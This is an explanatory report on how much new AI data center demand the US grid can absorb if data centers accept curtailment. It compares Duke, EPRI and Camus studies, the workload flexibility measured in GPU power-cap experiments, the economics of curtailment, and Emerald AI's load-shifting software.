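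Sivaram, then a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, appears in Latitude Media's coverage of the February 2025 study. On the day the study came out, the Council published a post that called it "stunning" and described it as evidence that data centers could expand massively without new power plants or grid infrastructure. Norris and colleagues had explicitly warned against that reading. They wrote that the country would still need to expand the grid and build plants for peak demand, and that flexibility could get more use out of the existing system in the meantime.

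Tyler Norris, the study's lead author, was a PhD student at the time and has since taken an energy policy role at Google, according to Latitude Media. The study uses public federal data and a simple method, so critics can check the arithmetic.

### How the estimate works

Norris and colleagues used hourly demand data from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the grid operators and utilities that keep supply and demand matched in their areas. Together these serve about 95 percent of US peak demand. For each one, the researchers found the highest summer and winter demand in the nine years and assumed the system could serve that much in the same season but no more. They then added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total exceeded that season's peak, the new customers had to cut their use by the difference.

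Let L be the new load in megawatts, D the existing demand in a given hour, and P the old peak for that season. Then:

Cut in that hour = D + L − P, or zero if this is negative

Curtailment rate = all the cuts in a year ÷ (L × 8,760 hours)

The denominator is the energy the new load would use if it ran at full power all year. The "headroom" is the largest L for which the average curtailment rate over the nine years stays within a chosen limit.

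Suppose a 1,000 MW data center connects to a system with a record peak of 10,000 MW. On an afternoon when everyone else uses 9,300 MW, the total would be 10,300 MW, so the data center has to cut its use by 300 MW, to 700 MW. If it cuts an average of 300 MW for 60 hours a year, it uses 18,000 MWh less. At full power all year it would use 8.76 million MWh, so the curtailment rate is about 0.2 percent.

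A 1,500 MW data center would have to give up a much larger share of its energy. The excess in each of those 60 hours would rise by 500 MW, to an average of 800 MW, so the data center would give up at least 48,000 MWh, or 0.37 percent of its energy. The actual figure would be higher, because the larger site would also exceed the old peak in hours when the smaller one did not.

Norris and colleagues got these results for the 22 systems:

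| Limit on energy given up | New load that fits | Hours a year with a cut | Hours with a cut of more than half | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 12 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 22 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 43 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 204 | 4.5 hours |

About 60 of the 98 GW is in five systems: PJM (18 GW), MISO (15), Texas (10), the Southwest Power Pool (10) and Southern Company (8).

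At 0.5 percent, cuts would total 177 hours a year and last two hours on average. The trade magazine T&D World mistakenly gave the yearly total as roughly two hours. At 0.25 percent, a data center would face around 50 brief cuts, most of them partial. Together they involve as much energy as switching off for 90 percent of a single day, as Norris told Latitude Media, but they require very different planning.

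### What "50% utilized" means

The same study is a likely source of the 50 percent figure. Norris and colleagues calculated each system's load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand, and found that it averaged 53 percent and ranged from 43 to 61 percent. The Energy Department's earlier *Grid 2030* report, quoted in a document on EPRI's website, gave a national load factor of about 55 percent and concluded that the system's assets were in use about half the time.

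Load factor is slightly higher than grid utilization because it compares average demand with the highest demand on record, and the system can deliver somewhat more than that. With a load factor of 53 percent and a 15 percent reserve above the peak, utilization would be 46 percent. Sivaram's "50% utilized on average" is therefore a fair round number.

The grid runs at half capacity only on average, and in the hours that matter most to a planner it runs close to its limit. Utility Dive reported that the director of the Utilize Coalition, which co-sponsored a study on making better use of the grid, said the grid runs at half capacity "at any given hour", but this is wrong for those hours.

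This is also why demand on a half-used grid cannot come close to doubling. The Duke estimate of 98 GW is only about 13 percent of the 22 systems' combined peak. Even if data centers gave up 5 percent of their energy, the new load would equal 29 percent of the peak. Regions where demand is extreme for a few hours and much lower the rest of the time have the most room for their size, and regions with steady demand have the least.

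### What the Duke method leaves out

The method's biggest omission is the limits of power lines. It treats each balancing authority as if any plant in it could supply any customer, so the table lists 18 GW of room for PJM whether the data centers are spread across 13 states or concentrated in one Virginia county. Norris and colleagues acknowledge that a new customer could keep regional demand below its peak and still overload a local line.

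The method also uses only past demand and doesn't model power plants. Plants break down, and some need hours to start. The risk of a shortage also isn't always highest when demand peaks. In a region with a lot of solar power, it may be highest after sunset, when demand has eased a little but solar output has disappeared, and the formula would show spare room at that hour.

A data center that gives up 0.5 percent of its energy on average over nine years could lose much more in a year with a severe cold spell. Its owner would have to size the batteries for that year.

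Norris and colleagues point out that some of their assumptions make the estimate too low. Real data centers do not draw constant power, so they would exceed the old peak less often than the calculation implies. Grid operators also keep a reserve above the highest past demand, which the study does not count as room for new customers. I would not add much for the reserve, since it exists largely to cover plant failures, which the method ignores.

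Finally, the estimate is based on the grid from 2016 to 2024, and demand has grown since. PJM forecasts 30 GW of data center growth by 2030, which exceeds both the 18 GW that Duke found there at 0.5 percent and the 24 GW at 1 percent. PJM now expects its capacity surplus to become a deficit of nearly 27 GW by 2035, according to the University of Chicago's climate institute.

### How deep the cuts have to be

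In November 2026, Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, researchers at EPRI and elsewhere, tested the alliance's number in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*. They used a national model that simulates power plants, batteries and the main transmission links between 16 regions hour by hour. They held the country's power plants and batteries at 2024 levels, added between 10 and 150 GW of constant demand, and had the model place that demand where it would need the fewest cuts. The figures below are averages across the regions, weighted by how much new demand each received.

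| New load | Energy given up | Hours a year with a cut | Separate events | Deepest cut | Longest event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | under 0.1% | 2 | 1 | 53% | 2 hours |
| 50 GW | under 0.1% | 16 | 7 | 79% | 5 hours |
| 75 GW | 0.2% | 62 | 17 | 88% | 8 hours |
| 100 GW | 0.5% | 146 | 33 | 97% | 13 hours |
| 150 GW | 1.5% | 459 | 72 | 98% | 26 hours |

The two studies agree almost exactly on how much new demand the grid can take if that demand gives up 0.5 percent of its yearly energy. In the Duke study, Norris and colleagues found room for 98 GW, and Johnson and colleagues later found room for 100 GW. This is good evidence for the Duke arithmetic, because the newer model includes much that the Duke method left out.

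At 100 GW, the cuts are fewer than in the Duke study but longer, averaging about five hours and reaching 43 hours in one region. In nearly every region, the new data centers also have to cut more than 90 percent of their demand in at least one hour of the year. At 50 GW, this is already true in 14 of the 16 regions.

Norris and colleagues stressed that data centers could keep at least half of their power in 88 percent of the hours that required a cut. The two findings are compatible because theirs describes a typical hour with a cut, while the other describes the worst hour. The Duke formula leads to the same conclusion. When existing demand reaches its old record, D equals P, and the required cut is L, all of the new load. In the earlier example, a 1,000 MW data center that could shed only a quarter of its demand would still draw 750 MW in that hour, which the system would have to supply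 from its reserves.

The flexibility behind the 100 GW is moderate when measured by the energy given up in a year, but not in the worst hours, which are the ones Sivaram mentions. Using software to slow down part of the computing would not be enough by itself. Johnson and colleagues note that one AI data center has demonstrated a 25 percent cut for three hours, far short of what their model requires. For the deepest cuts, a site would have to shut down or run almost entirely on its own batteries and generators. That equipment would be expensive for the few hours it ran. It would also come from the same strained supply chains as the utility's equipment, so some of the new capacity would move from the utility's side of the meter to the customer's.

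Johnson and colleagues conclude that 100 GW is about twice what the grid can take in their idealized cases, given practical limits on curtailment and the effects on the power system. This conclusion involves some judgment, because their results don't change sharply at 50 GW and a data center with full on-site backup might accept 146 hours of cuts a year to get its connection. But they describe their estimates as upper bounds, because the model omits other constraints that could reduce the room further.

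Even 50 GW would exceed the 49 GW that data centers add to US peak demand between 2024 and 2030 in EPRI's medium projection. The existing fleet could in principle serve all of that growth if data centers accepted cuts in up to about 20 hours a year. But much of the spare capacity is coal and gas plants, which would run more often. In the model, allowing new plants made the electricity for the new load up to 24 percent less carbon-intensive than relying on the existing fleet.

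### The room is often in the wrong place

These results all assume that developers build where the grid has room. In the EPRI model, the first 10 GW needs no cuts because batteries can discharge at a more useful time. But 90 percent of it has to go to California, Texas and the southern mountain states, the only regions with more than 1 GW of batteries available to do this. As the total grows, a larger share goes to big systems, particularly the Southeast, where demand comes close to its peak in relatively few hours.

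Developers also consider other factors when choosing sites, such as land, water, workers and fiber-optic cables. When Johnson and colleagues distributed the 49 GW according to announced projects, the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, received about 13 GW, compared with less than 4 GW under the model's placement. Without new power plants, data centers there would face cuts in more than 550 hours a year, spread over 88 events, and lose about 2 percent of their energy. Under the model's placement, no region lost more than 0.1 percent.

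With data centers at their announced locations, six regions exceeded 0.1 percent, including Texas and the Ohio Valley. Some exceeded it by much less than the South Atlantic, which accounts for most of the difference in the national averages. Flexibility therefore helps least where the queue for power is most notorious, unless developers can be persuaded to build elsewhere or the region adds supply.

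A faster connection might persuade some of them. *Shift or curtail?* (Khanal, Roh and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues of a 2 GW data center on a synthetic Texas grid. Taking the data center's flexibility into account raised the number of workable sites by up to 21 percent. Planners could also approve such sites in advance, cutting the connection time from years to months.

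### Six sites on a real network

A regional model cannot show whether a particular substation has room. The Camus study, *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), is the best public evidence on this because it used a PJM utility's actual transmission data. It gives results for each of its six sites, all within about 125 miles of each other.

Two of the sites could take a 500 MW data center with no transmission problem. Three could supply between 314 and 326 MW at all times, and fell short of the data center's demand for only 7 to 13 hours a year, never for more than five hours in a row. The sixth site, labeled Hare, had firm capacity for only 154 MW. It fell short in 35 hours a year, by as much as 281 MW, and one shortfall lasted 16 hours.

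These limits apply to power lines. The authors also assumed that PJM had no surplus power plants, and estimated that a regional shortage would add about 32 hours of cuts a year for the non-firm part of each site's service. The cuts would come in two or three events during extreme weather, each lasting up to about 16 hours.

How much equipment a developer has to buy depends on the site. At the mildest of the four constrained sites, a 25 percent reduction in computing would have only just covered the shortfall in transmission. Hare needed the same reduction plus about 200 MW of batteries and gas generators. A utility could not have seen this difference in a figure for PJM as a whole.

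The study is much weaker evidence on how many years flexibility saves, because it did not measure any actual connection times. Brancucci and colleagues assumed that building a data center and its basic connection takes two years, while major transmission upgrades take five to seven. Their headline result of three to five years is the difference between the two. The assumptions are reasonable, and the network analysis supports the idea that a flexible site could avoid waiting for the upgrades.

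It also tested the sites one at a time. Two of them are only about ten miles apart, so a data center at one could use up spare transmission capacity that the other would need. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research raised a broader objection, telling Latitude Media that connecting or disconnecting such a large customer changes power flows across PJM and could require upgrades in a completely different area.

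Carlo Brancucci, Encoord's chief executive, says the simulations covered all 8,760 hours of the year and included failures of lines and power plants, as a utility's own study would. St. John reports this in *PJM needs flexible data centers. Here's a blueprint* and adds that outsiders have not been able to repeat the work because the network data are confidential. Camus had access because it sells software to utilities.

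Google, Camus and Encoord are members of the alliance and stand to gain from flexible connections. Google also reviewed the study before publication, and Sivaram advised its authors. These ties don't make the results wrong, but a utility with no commercial interest in them should repeat the study, preferably with several data centers connecting at once. Brancucci and colleagues caution that other sites may need cuts in more than 1 percent of hours.

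### How much new supply flexibility can replace

Planners want to know whether new demand would fit under an old peak, and also what they would still have to build if data centers were flexible. Khanal and colleagues modeled the second question for PJM in 2028, with 16.3 GW of data center demand. They assumed that 30 percent of the demand had to run immediately, 50 percent could move to another time or place, and 20 percent could be interrupted.

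Compared with completely inflexible data centers, this mix avoided 4.4 GW of new power plants and lowered the system's annual cost by about 6 percent, but PJM still needed more than 9 GW of new gas plants. Most of the benefit came from moving computing out of congested areas such as Dominion's territory in Virginia. Cutting demand was worth less once the researchers put realistic limits on how deep, long and frequent the cuts could be. A company that shifts its work from Virginia to Ohio may therefore help PJM more than the regional calculation suggests, as long as the grid in Ohio has spare capacity.

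Duke's follow-up study also found only a modest benefit from the simplest kind of flexibility. Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing modeled data centers that disconnect completely from the grid in the most expensive 1 or 2 percent of peak hours. In their model, this reduced the construction of new gas plants by up to 15 percent, or roughly 12 GW, according to Latitude Media. Flexibility throughout the year had a larger effect, avoiding about half of the new gas capacity in the most ambitious scenarios. The Nicholas Institute asks readers to treat these figures as illustrations of broad trends.

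This follow-up is probably also the source of a criticism that has circulated since the alliance's launch. Nexithon Technologies' *The fastest way to connect a data centre* (2026) dismisses the 100 GW figure as advocacy and says Duke found that flexible data centers would lower the system's peak by only 1 to 2 percent. Duke's summaries of the work do not report this finding. The 1 or 2 percent in Ross and Ewing's scenarios is the share of peak hours in which they assumed data centers would disconnect.

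## Which AI computing can be slowed, paused or moved

The alliance's second premise is that data centers can cut their grid draw far enough and for long enough when the system is short of capacity. Customers lose computing only if the operator cuts the draw by slowing their work. Knowledge Problem's *Data Centers, Flexibility, and the Architecture of the Grid* describes a site that switches to its own power as flexible "at the meter" while its computers keep running.

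### Six ways to draw less from the grid

| Method | How fast it works | How long it can last | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the chips' power | Seconds | As long as users accept slower work | Lost output |
| Pause jobs after saving a checkpoint | Once the job has saved its progress | Until the job's deadline | Lost output, plus time to save and restart |
| Delay batch work | At once, for jobs that have not started | Until the deadline | Spare capacity to catch up later |
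| Send requests to another region | Seconds to minutes, if the other site is ready | As long as that site has spare servers and power | Spare servers and slightly slower replies |
| Discharge batteries | Less than a second | Usually a few hours | Equipment that may stand idle most of the year |
| Run on-site generators | Seconds to minutes | As long as fuel and permits allow | Equipment, fuel and exhaust |

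Most AI computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs). An operator can set a power limit in watts for each GPU. The chip lowers its clock speed to stay under the limit, so jobs continue but run more slowly.

Pausing a job saves more power than slowing it, but the operator needs some warning to avoid losing work. A training job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of its progress from which it can restart after a failure. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) describes checkpoints as natural points to suspend work. With enough notice, the operator can save a checkpoint before stopping, and loses only the time spent paused, saving and reloading. An abrupt stop also loses any work done since the last checkpoint. If a job saves once an hour, that is an average of half an hour of work on every chip in the run.

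Delaying batch work, such as processing a large archive of documents, loses little output only if the data center has spare capacity. If an operator postpones an afternoon's batch jobs until night, when the chips would otherwise be idle, the company loses no output. But if the chips already run at full capacity around the clock, the postponed jobs displace other work, and the company permanently loses that output.

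A company can move work to another region only if the work tolerates the extra delay and the company has spare capacity at another site, according to Evolved Energy Research's *What Data Center Flexibility Really Costs*. The operator also has to move nearly all the work off a server before its power falls much. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a server with two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs running a language model of 27 billion parameters. It drew 1,375 W at 16 requests a second and still drew 1,185 W at one request a second. An operator who sent away 15 of every 16 requests would have cut the server's power by only 14 percent. The operator would save more power by concentrating the remaining requests on a few servers and switching the others off.

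### What a power cap costs in output

The largest set of measurements for training comes from Emerald AI. In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (2026), Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues ran training jobs on clusters of 8 to 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs, which can draw up to 700 W each. They did 131 runs of about 30 minutes, capping each GPU's power at 200 to 700 W, and recorded how many tokens (pieces of text) each job processed per second.

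For each job, they divided the percentage of power saved by the percentage of speed lost at each cap, and averaged the results into an index. Cutting power by 25 percent slows a job with an index of 1 by 25 percent and a job with an index of 2 by 12.5 percent.

| Kind of training job | Median index | Approximate speed lost if GPU power falls 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token | 1.27 | 20% |
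| Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them, trained from scratch | 1.43 | 17% |
| Mixture-of-experts models, fine-tuned (adapted to a narrower task) | 2.10 | 12% |

The last column is only a guide, because the index averages mild and severe caps, and the fine-tuning figure comes from only four configurations. Still, all 25 jobs scored above 1, from 1.10 to 2.67, so on average each job's speed fell by a smaller percentage than its power.

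Colangelo and colleagues attribute the differences to the fact that a capped H200 slows its processor but leaves its memory at full speed. A job that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory therefore slows down less than one that keeps the processor busy.

All the listed authors, including Sivaram, work at Emerald AI, so independent measurements are useful. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) tested H100 and H200 GPUs at a university computing center in Erlangen. With matrix multiplication keeping the processors busy, each additional 100 W between 500 and 700 W raised performance by only about 10 percent. Going down from 700 to 500 W therefore saves 29 percent of the power and reduces output by about 17 percent, which is in line with Emerald AI's results.

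In the memory test, the H100 kept its full memory speed even under a 200 W cap, while the H200 slowed down at 300 W and below. With its cap set to 200 W, the H200 still drew about 250 W. A utility that relies on the operator's cap instead of measuring the power could therefore overestimate the reduction by about 50 W per chip.

These percentages apply to the GPUs alone. In the server that Luo and colleagues tested, the GPUs accounted for 55 to 59 percent of the power, and capping them changed the other components' draw little. Suppose a server draws 10 kW, 6 kW of it for GPUs, and the operator wants to cut the total by 25 percent. If the whole 2.5 kW has to come from the GPUs, their power must fall by 42 percent. A dense training job with an index of 1.27 would then lose about a third of its speed, compared with the fifth in the table. The building's cooling system would also use less power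 because the server would produce less heat, so the loss of speed for a given cut at the site's meter would be somewhat smaller.

### Why one slow machine can hold up a training run

In a large training run, thousands of GPUs work on the same model. Often, each GPU processes its own share of the data, calculates how the model should change, and exchanges the result with the others. No GPU can start the next step until it has the combined result.

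Suppose 1,000 GPUs in one run each take one second per step, and the operator caps one of them so that it takes 1.25 seconds. The other 999 then wait a quarter of a second at every step, and the whole run loses 20 percent of its speed. An operator who needs a small reduction in power would therefore do better to cap every GPU in the run slightly, or to pause smaller jobs and leave the big run alone.

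Ujeniya and colleagues found that GPUs of the same model can run at notably different speeds under the same power cap, especially at 300 W or less. One H200 consistently used about 10 percent more power for its memory than the others did, which left less for computing. Since the slowest GPU limits the speed of the whole run, a deep cap may slow a very large run more than it slows a run on a few GPUs. The largest jobs in the Emerald AI study used 32 GPUs, while the biggest commercial runs use many thousands.

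An operator with many separate jobs has more choice about which to slow. Colangelo and colleagues simulated clusters of 100 jobs that had to cut their GPU power by 30 percent. Spreading the cut evenly wasted some output, because some jobs tolerate power caps much better than others. By estimating from chip readings which jobs those were, the simulated controller recovered 63 percent of the difference in output between an even split and the best possible one. This could help a cloud company with hundreds of small fine-tuning jobs, but not a laboratory that devotes a whole campus to one training run.

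### Work that someone is waiting for

Inference jobs range from a chatbot's reply to an overnight batch of a million documents, and they differ greatly in how long they can be delayed.

**Interactive inference** has to start responding within a second or so and keep up with the reader. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and H100 measurements in *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) show that larger batches draw more power. The operator can therefore save power by limiting how many requests each server handles at once, but power falls slowly at first. According to *inference-fleet-sim* (2026), which presents a planning tool based on this approach, an H100 with 128 simultaneous requests draws about 97 percent of its nominal power. The operator has to shrink the batch a lot to save much, and the requests it no longer accepts have to wait or go elsewhere. That may be tolerable for the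 usual demand response request, which *inference-fleet-sim* describes as a cut of 10 to 30 percent for 15 to 60 minutes. It is much less likely to work for the cuts of several hours that large amounts of flexible demand would require.

Lowering a power cap can also slow a model abruptly. Luo and colleagues gave their model math problems one at a time. Its speed stayed at about 48 tokens per second under caps from 600 W down to 400 W, but the 400 W cap saved just 5 percent of GPU power because each GPU drew only about 420 W to begin with. At 300 W, speed fell by a factor of 3.1 while GPU power fell by 29 percent. When the same server handled four requests a second, the 300 W cap caused no such slowdown and even reduced the energy used per token. An operator would have to test its own mix of work before promising a utility a particular cut in power.

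**Batch inference** is the easiest kind of inference to delay. Nobody is reading the answers as they appear, and each request is short, so the operator can pause between requests with almost no unfinished work to save. A customer who expects results by the next morning may not notice a three-hour pause, as long as the operator has enough computing capacity afterward to finish by the deadline.

**Long-running agents**, which carry out a task over many steps and use other software, fall between interactive and batch work. Luo and colleagues had an agent work through 50 programming tasks. A task used about 0.83 kWh, or roughly 35 minutes at the server's average draw of 1,406 W. The two GPUs together drew about 800 W while the model generated text and about 150 W while the agent ran commands or tests. The rest of the server stayed busy while those commands and tests ran.

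An operator could pause an AI agent between steps, when its work so far exists as text and files. Whether a pause is acceptable depends on how soon the user needs the result. A programmer who needs a bug fixed before a meeting will not accept a two-hour pause, but one who left the agent running overnight probably will. Some tasks also rely on outside connections that may expire during a pause. Agents compute in bursts, but the gaps between bursts don't give a well-run data center a chance to use less power, because it already fills them with other agents' requests.

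### How much of the work can wait

Training is the most flexible large category of AI computing, but its share appears to be falling. Latitude Media's *A reality check on flexible data centers*, from early 2026, calls inference the dominant workload and suggests that flexibility through software may end up as a niche for training sites, but gives no figures. *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention*, published by the energy think tank Ember in October 2026, projects that 87 percent of the world's data center capacity in 2030 will run cloud services, corporate computing and AI inference, and that only about 3 percent will be able to shift its demand. In seven of the nine markets it examined, shifting would lower peak demand by less than 0.6 percent.

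Ember's 3 percent figure covers all data centers, including those that already have connections and run email or banking systems. The alliance's proposal concerns new AI sites, where training probably makes up a larger share of the computing. Ember also assumes that inference must respond instantly, but batch jobs and some agents can wait. Its figure is therefore likely too low for the sites that want faster connections, though it is a good reason to doubt that existing data centers could add much flexibility.

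Boston University researchers, however, found through modeling that training and inference could offer flexibility of 18 to 55 percent of their average power and still meet service requirements, Construction Dive reports. In *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026), by contrast, training supplied 84 percent of the simulated reduction and inference 16 percent. This is largely because the model assumed that the inference sites were smaller, had to serve urgent requests in full, and could reduce the rest of their work to no less than 78 percent of its power.

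A campus that runs both training and inference can protect its users by slowing the training first. *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support* (2026) proposes a similar division, with inference as the main service and training as the adjustable part. This works as long as there is enough training to cut. If training uses 30 MW of a campus's 100 MW, pausing all of it cannot deliver a 50 MW reduction.

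Whether computing can be delayed also depends on who controls the work. Knowledge Problem points out that an AI company such as OpenAI can postpone its own training, but much of the work at a cloud company such as Amazon's AWS belongs to customers. The cloud company would have to persuade or pay them to accept interruptions, or guess which of their jobs can wait.

### Should such expensive chips ever idle?

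The main objection to slowing AI computing is that the chips cost far more than the electricity. Jason Hoffman of the data center company Switch made a similar point about equipment failures in Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026). He said that when a pump or breaker fails, the main loss is the revenue from the offline computers, not the price of the part.

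A rough calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts five years, and uses 1 kW including its share of the server and cooling. It has to earn about 68 cents an hour to cover its purchase price, while its electricity, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs 8 cents an hour. Electricity would have to become more than eight times as expensive before it made sense to switch the chip off, and wholesale prices rarely go that high. Demand response payments are also usually too small to justify switching it off.

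A faster connection is a much larger reward. Suppose a data center loses 0.5 percent of its output to flexibility every year, and revenue stays constant. Those losses would take 200 years to equal the output lost in a one-year delay (1 ÷ 0.005 = 200), however valuable an hour of computing on its chips is. Reuters' *Stressed US grid forcing data centers to get more flexible* (2026) cites an estimate by the IT consultancy Heunets that downtime costs technology companies about $9,000 a minute. At that rate, losing 0.5 percent of the year, or 44 hours, would cost about $24 million, and a one-year delay would cost about $4.7 billion.

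This comparison overstates the benefit of flexibility in one respect. A developer who has to wait can usually postpone buying the chips, so the delay costs a year's profit, whereas curtailing a data center reduces revenue but leaves nearly all its costs in place. If profit is a fifth of revenue, the losses from curtailment equal the loss from a year's delay after 40 years instead of 200. Flexibility is still a good bargain for equipment that lasts five years, and for most buildings.

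The result depends more on location. In the EPRI model, flexible data centers at announced sites in the South Atlantic region lost about 2 percent of their energy each year. At that rate, and with profit at a fifth of revenue, the losses would equal the cost of a one-year delay after only ten years. A commitment of 20 or 30 years would be justified only if it saved the developer several years of waiting or if batteries covered some of the cuts.

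Instead of waiting for a grid connection, a developer might find another site with firm power or build its own generation, and open just as soon as it would with a flexible connection. The cost of flexibility should then be compared with the extra cost of that site or power plant, which may be far less than a year's profit. *Nvidia And Google Form AI Energy Management Alliance* (Greenbaum, 2026) reports that skeptics similarly question whether developers will invest in flexibility if a standard project gets them running sooner.

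The hours when power is scarce may also be the hours when computing earns the most, since a heat wave on a weekday afternoon can coincide with the busiest hours for office users. If the lost hours bring in three times the average revenue, losing 0.5 percent of output costs 1.5 percent of revenue. Training is less affected because an hour of progress is worth about the same at any time of day.

Contracts with customers cause the most trouble, because even a short interruption can do disproportionate damage. Data center operators often promise "five nines", or 99.999 percent availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Going 44 hours without power would exceed that limit more than 500 times over, and the operator could owe penalties or lose the customer. To keep such a contract, the operator has to exempt some of the computing from the cuts or run it on backup power.

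### What operators say about it

Microsoft still requires 99.999 percent reliability for a planned 2.67-gigawatt AI campus in West Texas, according to Fortune. Chris James, chief executive of the campus's developer, Joulent, said the extra engineering time this requires will delay the start of power delivery from 2027 to 2028. Accepting a later start for more reliable power is nearly the reverse of the alliance's bargain. The requirement does not rule out a flexible grid connection, but the site would need enough power of its own to keep the computers running through every cut in grid power.

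John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, recalled a meeting about a year earlier in which another large company defended the five nines, but said "I don't think anybody's doing that now" (Geman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*). Microsoft's requirement, which Fortune reported only three months before, suggests otherwise.

OpenAI has committed to cutting power use at its planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, by up to 1,000 MW at times of high demand, under a 25-year agreement with Georgia Power. The campus needs about 3,200 MW, so the maximum cut is 31 percent of its demand, more than the 25 percent cut that one AI data center sustained for three hours in an Emerald AI trial. OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program*, from November 2026, extends the idea to its future campuses. If the Georgia campus lost 0.5 percent of its output each year to these reductions,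 it would lose about 12.5 percent of one year's output over 25 years.

According to *Your Flexible Load Still Has a Day Job* (Barnard, 2026), Google told the grid operator MISO in February 2026 that flexibility is a finite resource to use sparingly, mainly in emergencies and the periods just before them. It also said that some work cannot stop or wait without consequences for customers. The next month, Google announced its 1 GW of agreements with utilities, which rely on reducing or shifting selected machine-learning work. What Google told MISO is compatible with these agreements if utilities rarely need the full gigawatt, but the two would conflict if a region added so much flexible demand that cuts became routine.

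Some operators may have little flexibility to offer. Industry sources told Reuters that traditional cloud data centers that store data at a single site need constant power because an interruption could compromise the data. Latitude Media also questions whether developers will sign agreements that require them to be flexible indefinitely, since they would have to keep reducing their power use long after they had benefited from the early connection.

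### Whether batteries make the question moot

Batteries can largely cover short cuts in grid power, so the operator does not need to know which jobs can wait, and its customers do not need to agree to anything. Aligned Data Centers is using a 31 MW battery at a site near Portland, which is expected to let the site open two years early, according to Latitude Media.

Most data centers already have batteries, but these typically last only until the backup generators start. Using them for the grid can leave too little charge for an outage. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity Through Coordinated Grid and Data Center Flexibility* (2026) notes that earlier studies recognized this limit. An operator therefore has to keep part of the charge in reserve or buy a second, larger set.

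Battery size becomes a problem when cuts last longer. A 50 MW cut needs 200 MWh of storage for four hours and 650 MWh for 13 hours, the average length of the longest events in the EPRI model with 100 GW of new demand. Slowing the computing can reduce the storage needed. If software provides 20 MW of the cut, the battery supplies only 30 MW, and the 13-hour requirement falls to 390 MWh. Sivaram told Latitude Media that software is also cheaper and takes only weeks to install, without new permits. Emerald AI sells that software, but the reduction in battery size doesn't depend on who supplies it.

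Evolved Energy Research modeled the cost of on-site equipment in California's grid region. When there are few flexible data centers and cuts are rare, the cheapest option is the equipment with the lowest purchase price, even if it is expensive to run. In the model, this was emergency diesel generators running for a small number of hours a year. As more flexible data centers connect, the cuts cover more hours and operators need costlier equipment. If regulators allow only storage, operators need batteries, which are expensive per hour of use if they run only during rare cuts. A battery can pay for itself if day and night electricity prices differ enough for the owner to charge and discharge it often. But if the owner discharges it every afternoon to save money, it may be half empty when the utility asks for a cut.

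Many data centers already own backup generators, which can cover long winter cold spells that would exhaust a battery. During a storm in early 2026, the Department of Energy told data centers in PJM's territory to run on their generators to free up power for the grid, Reuters reports. Latitude Media considers this a short-term solution because of the generators' emissions and limits on how often they may run. A site that has used up its permitted hours, or whose neighbors object to the exhaust, still has to decide which computing to stop.

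## Emerald AI's software and its field tests

Emerald AI's software, Emerald Conductor, decides which computing to slow or stop when the grid is short of power. The company and its partners have published detailed results from tests in Phoenix, in London, and at a pair of sites in Virginia and Illinois. Each test used a cluster that draws roughly a thousandth as much power as a 100 MW data center.

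### The company and its investors

Sivaram traces the company to a conversation in about 2024 with the president of a large public power utility, who complained that every data center in line wanted power immediately and around the clock. Sivaram, who had held climate policy jobs in the Biden administration, founded Emerald AI that year, according to *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (Dina, 2026). The chief scientist, Ayse Coskun, is a Boston University professor who had already studied how supercomputing centers could adjust their power demand to the grid's needs.

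Emerald AI launched publicly in July 2025 and has since announced four rounds of funding, worth almost $220 million in total.

| Announced | Amount | Some of the investors |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $24.5 million | Radical Ventures, Nvidia's NVentures, John Kerry, Jeff Dean, Fei-Fei Li |
| October 2025 | $18 million | Radical Ventures, Lowercarbon Capital |
| March 2026 | $25 million | Energy Impact Partners, NVentures, Eaton, GE Vernova, Siemens |
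| August 2026 | $150 million | Energize Capital, DCVC, Nvidia, RWE, Aramco Ventures |

Kerry, the former US climate envoy, was once Sivaram's boss. In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of the CIA and other US intelligence agencies, is also an investor in Emerald AI.

In February 2026, Axios's *Nvidia-backed Emerald AI raising $25M to cut data center energy demand* (2026) cited sources who said the company was worth about $250 million. The August round valued it at $1.05 billion, although the first commercial data center built around its software had not yet opened.

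Many of the investors could also become customers or business partners. SiliconANGLE reports that twelve Fortune Global 500 companies own stakes and sit on an advisory board that works with Emerald AI to integrate its product with theirs. One investor, the power producer RWE, is also a launch partner of the alliance. Nvidia can help most with distribution, because it plans to build power flexibility into the reference designs it offers to cloud companies. These investments are good evidence that large companies expect a market for the software, but little evidence of how well it would work at a full-size site.

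### How the software works

A cut starts with a request from a utility or grid operator. The request gives the size of the cut, when it starts, how long it lasts, and how quickly the data center should ramp down and back up. For example, a utility might ask a cluster drawing 100 kW to go down to 75 kW from 4 p.m. to 7 p.m.

Conductor sorts the cluster's jobs by how much slowdown their owners accept. The Phoenix trial used four tiers. Jobs in Flex 0 had to run at full speed, while jobs in Flex 1, 2 and 3 could lose up to 10, 25 and 50 percent of their speed, averaged over three to six hours. In London, Conductor took the priorities from SLURM, a program that many computing centers already use to schedule jobs.

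Next, a model predicts how much power each possible action would save and how much it would slow each job. In Phoenix, the typical error in predicting the cluster's power was 4.5 percent of its average draw. For the 100 kW cluster, that is 4.5 kW, nearly a fifth of the cut the utility wants. So even with good predictions, a utility has to rely on measurements of the actual power.

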